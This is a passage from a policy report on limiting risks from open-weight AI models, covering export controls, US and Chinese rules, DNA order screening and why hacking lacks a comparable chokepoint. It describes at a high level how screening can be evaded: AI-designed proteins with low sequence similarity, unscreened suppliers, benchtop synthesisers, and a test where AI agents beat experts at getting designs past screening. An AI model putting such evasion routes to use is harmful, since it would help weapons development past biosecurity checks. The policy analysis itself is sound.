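Checks also have to be practical. Anthropic switched off two models in June because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that don't meet their aims, and that companies providing access to models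 are often best placed to act.

Between late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test that open models help real attackers, though it doesn't show whether the attacker would have failed without one. A hosting service could have noticed and cut off the attack only if the attacker was using its copy of the model.

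### American and Chinese rules on open weights

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, recommended monitoring open-weight models rather than restricting them. *Public Safety*, a chapter of its report, acknowledged that nobody could feasibly reverse a release. But it found that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than they could find online, and that the added risk of hacking was unclear.

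The government's first controls on weights were part of a January 2025 rule on chips and AI, which Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. Gomes points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were public, which left most open development outside export controls. The government announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally did so in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

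By 2026 officials were considering much stronger measures. Sharma lists sanctions, liability for hosts, and the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that can't receive certain American goods without a licence. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that as of mid-October the government had not added Chinese open-model developers to the list over distillation. Z.ai was already on it for other reasons and still published GLM-5.3.

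Congress has mostly restricted what the government itself uses. For example, a December 2025 defence law ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma writes that an outright ban on downloads may not be lawful. Even a lawful ban would be hard to enforce against people who already had the files.

The bills before Congress in September 2026 had different aims. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A power to block releases could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but a Chinese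 company could still publish one from China.

The main practical objection to strict American rules, raised by Just Security, is that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow Chinese progress and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that open models should have to meet the same safety requirements as closed ones. Tests before release are compatible with both arguments because they would stop only the models that failed.

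The Chinese government has more influence over the leading open models because most of their developers are Chinese. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. It covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites and apps.

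The exemption resembles the one in the American rule of 2025, and both reflect the fact that a government can't recall published files. But China's draft would give open-source exports a simplified licence, which officials could still delay or refuse. If a company needed that licence before publishing a restricted model for the first time, China would have a chokepoint that the United States lacks.

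If China had kept all its leading models private, open models would have been about three months further behind the frontier in early December. China may not want that delay. Its government has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence, according to the House committees, though it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

### Screening orders for DNA

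Someone who wants to build a virus from a computer design needs physical DNA. Specialised companies make DNA to order, and before making a sequence they can compare it with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls this step a critical control point because a sequence has to pass through it however it was designed.

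Controls on DNA supply matter because many biological AI tools are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 such tools and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those it classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. Better security at AI companies won't make these tools unavailable, but a DNA supplier can still refuse an order.

Current evidence also suggests that the physical steps remain a barrier. In a trial with 153 participants, access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to building viruses. But in a 2026 study of biological tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. AI seems to help more with design than with laboratory work. Some researchers argue that the laboratory trials understate the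 danger because practical skill is less of an obstacle than people assume, which would make control over supplies even more important.

Many screening systems rely heavily on similarity to known dangerous sequences, so they may miss AI-designed proteins that do the same job with a very different sequence. In one harmless example, a model produced a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Chan and colleagues also report a test in which every AI agent did better than the median expert at getting designs past screening. They want safeguards that consider what a design does and what it is for, which is harder than matching it against a list.

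Benchtop machines that make DNA are another gap, because users can make it in their own laboratories without ordering from an outside supplier. Manufacturers could build screening into the machines, but a government would have to ensure that all of them did and that owners couldn't turn it off. People who already work with dangerous organisms may not need to order anything.

Coverage matters more than the average detection rate. Suppose suppliers with 90% of the market screen their orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones (both figures are invented). They would stop about 86% of dangerous orders placed at random (0.90 × 0.95). But an attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would go to one of them. Getting those suppliers to screen would do more against a determined attacker than raising the detection rate from 95% to 99%.

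Unlike a chip threshold, screening doesn't lose its value just because training gets cheaper. How long it stays useful depends on whether detection keeps up with AI design and how quickly unscreened machines spread. Screening makes each attempt less likely to succeed for as long as suppliers maintain it, but it doesn't guarantee a delay of any fixed number of months.

### Why hacking has no equivalent step

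Besides a target, a hacker needs a computer and an internet connection, which people also need for ordinary work. The model's output is already in the form the attacker needs, because an attack on software is itself software. The attacker therefore doesn't need a specialised supplier, who could ask what an order is for. NTIA noted in 2024 that tools for attacking computers were already free online, whereas making a biological weapon required materials, laboratory equipment and expertise.

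Some services that operate between hackers and their victims can disrupt attacks. Internet companies can take down malicious websites, and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze stolen money. But attackers can replace a website within minutes, and freezing funds won't stop a spy or saboteur who doesn't need to move money.

The best control point is usually the target's own software. A company such as Mozilla can shorten its patch gap, which protects users whichever AI model an attacker has. But each company controls only its own products. A hospital that runs hundreds of programs depends on all of their makers to release updates and on its own staff to install them.
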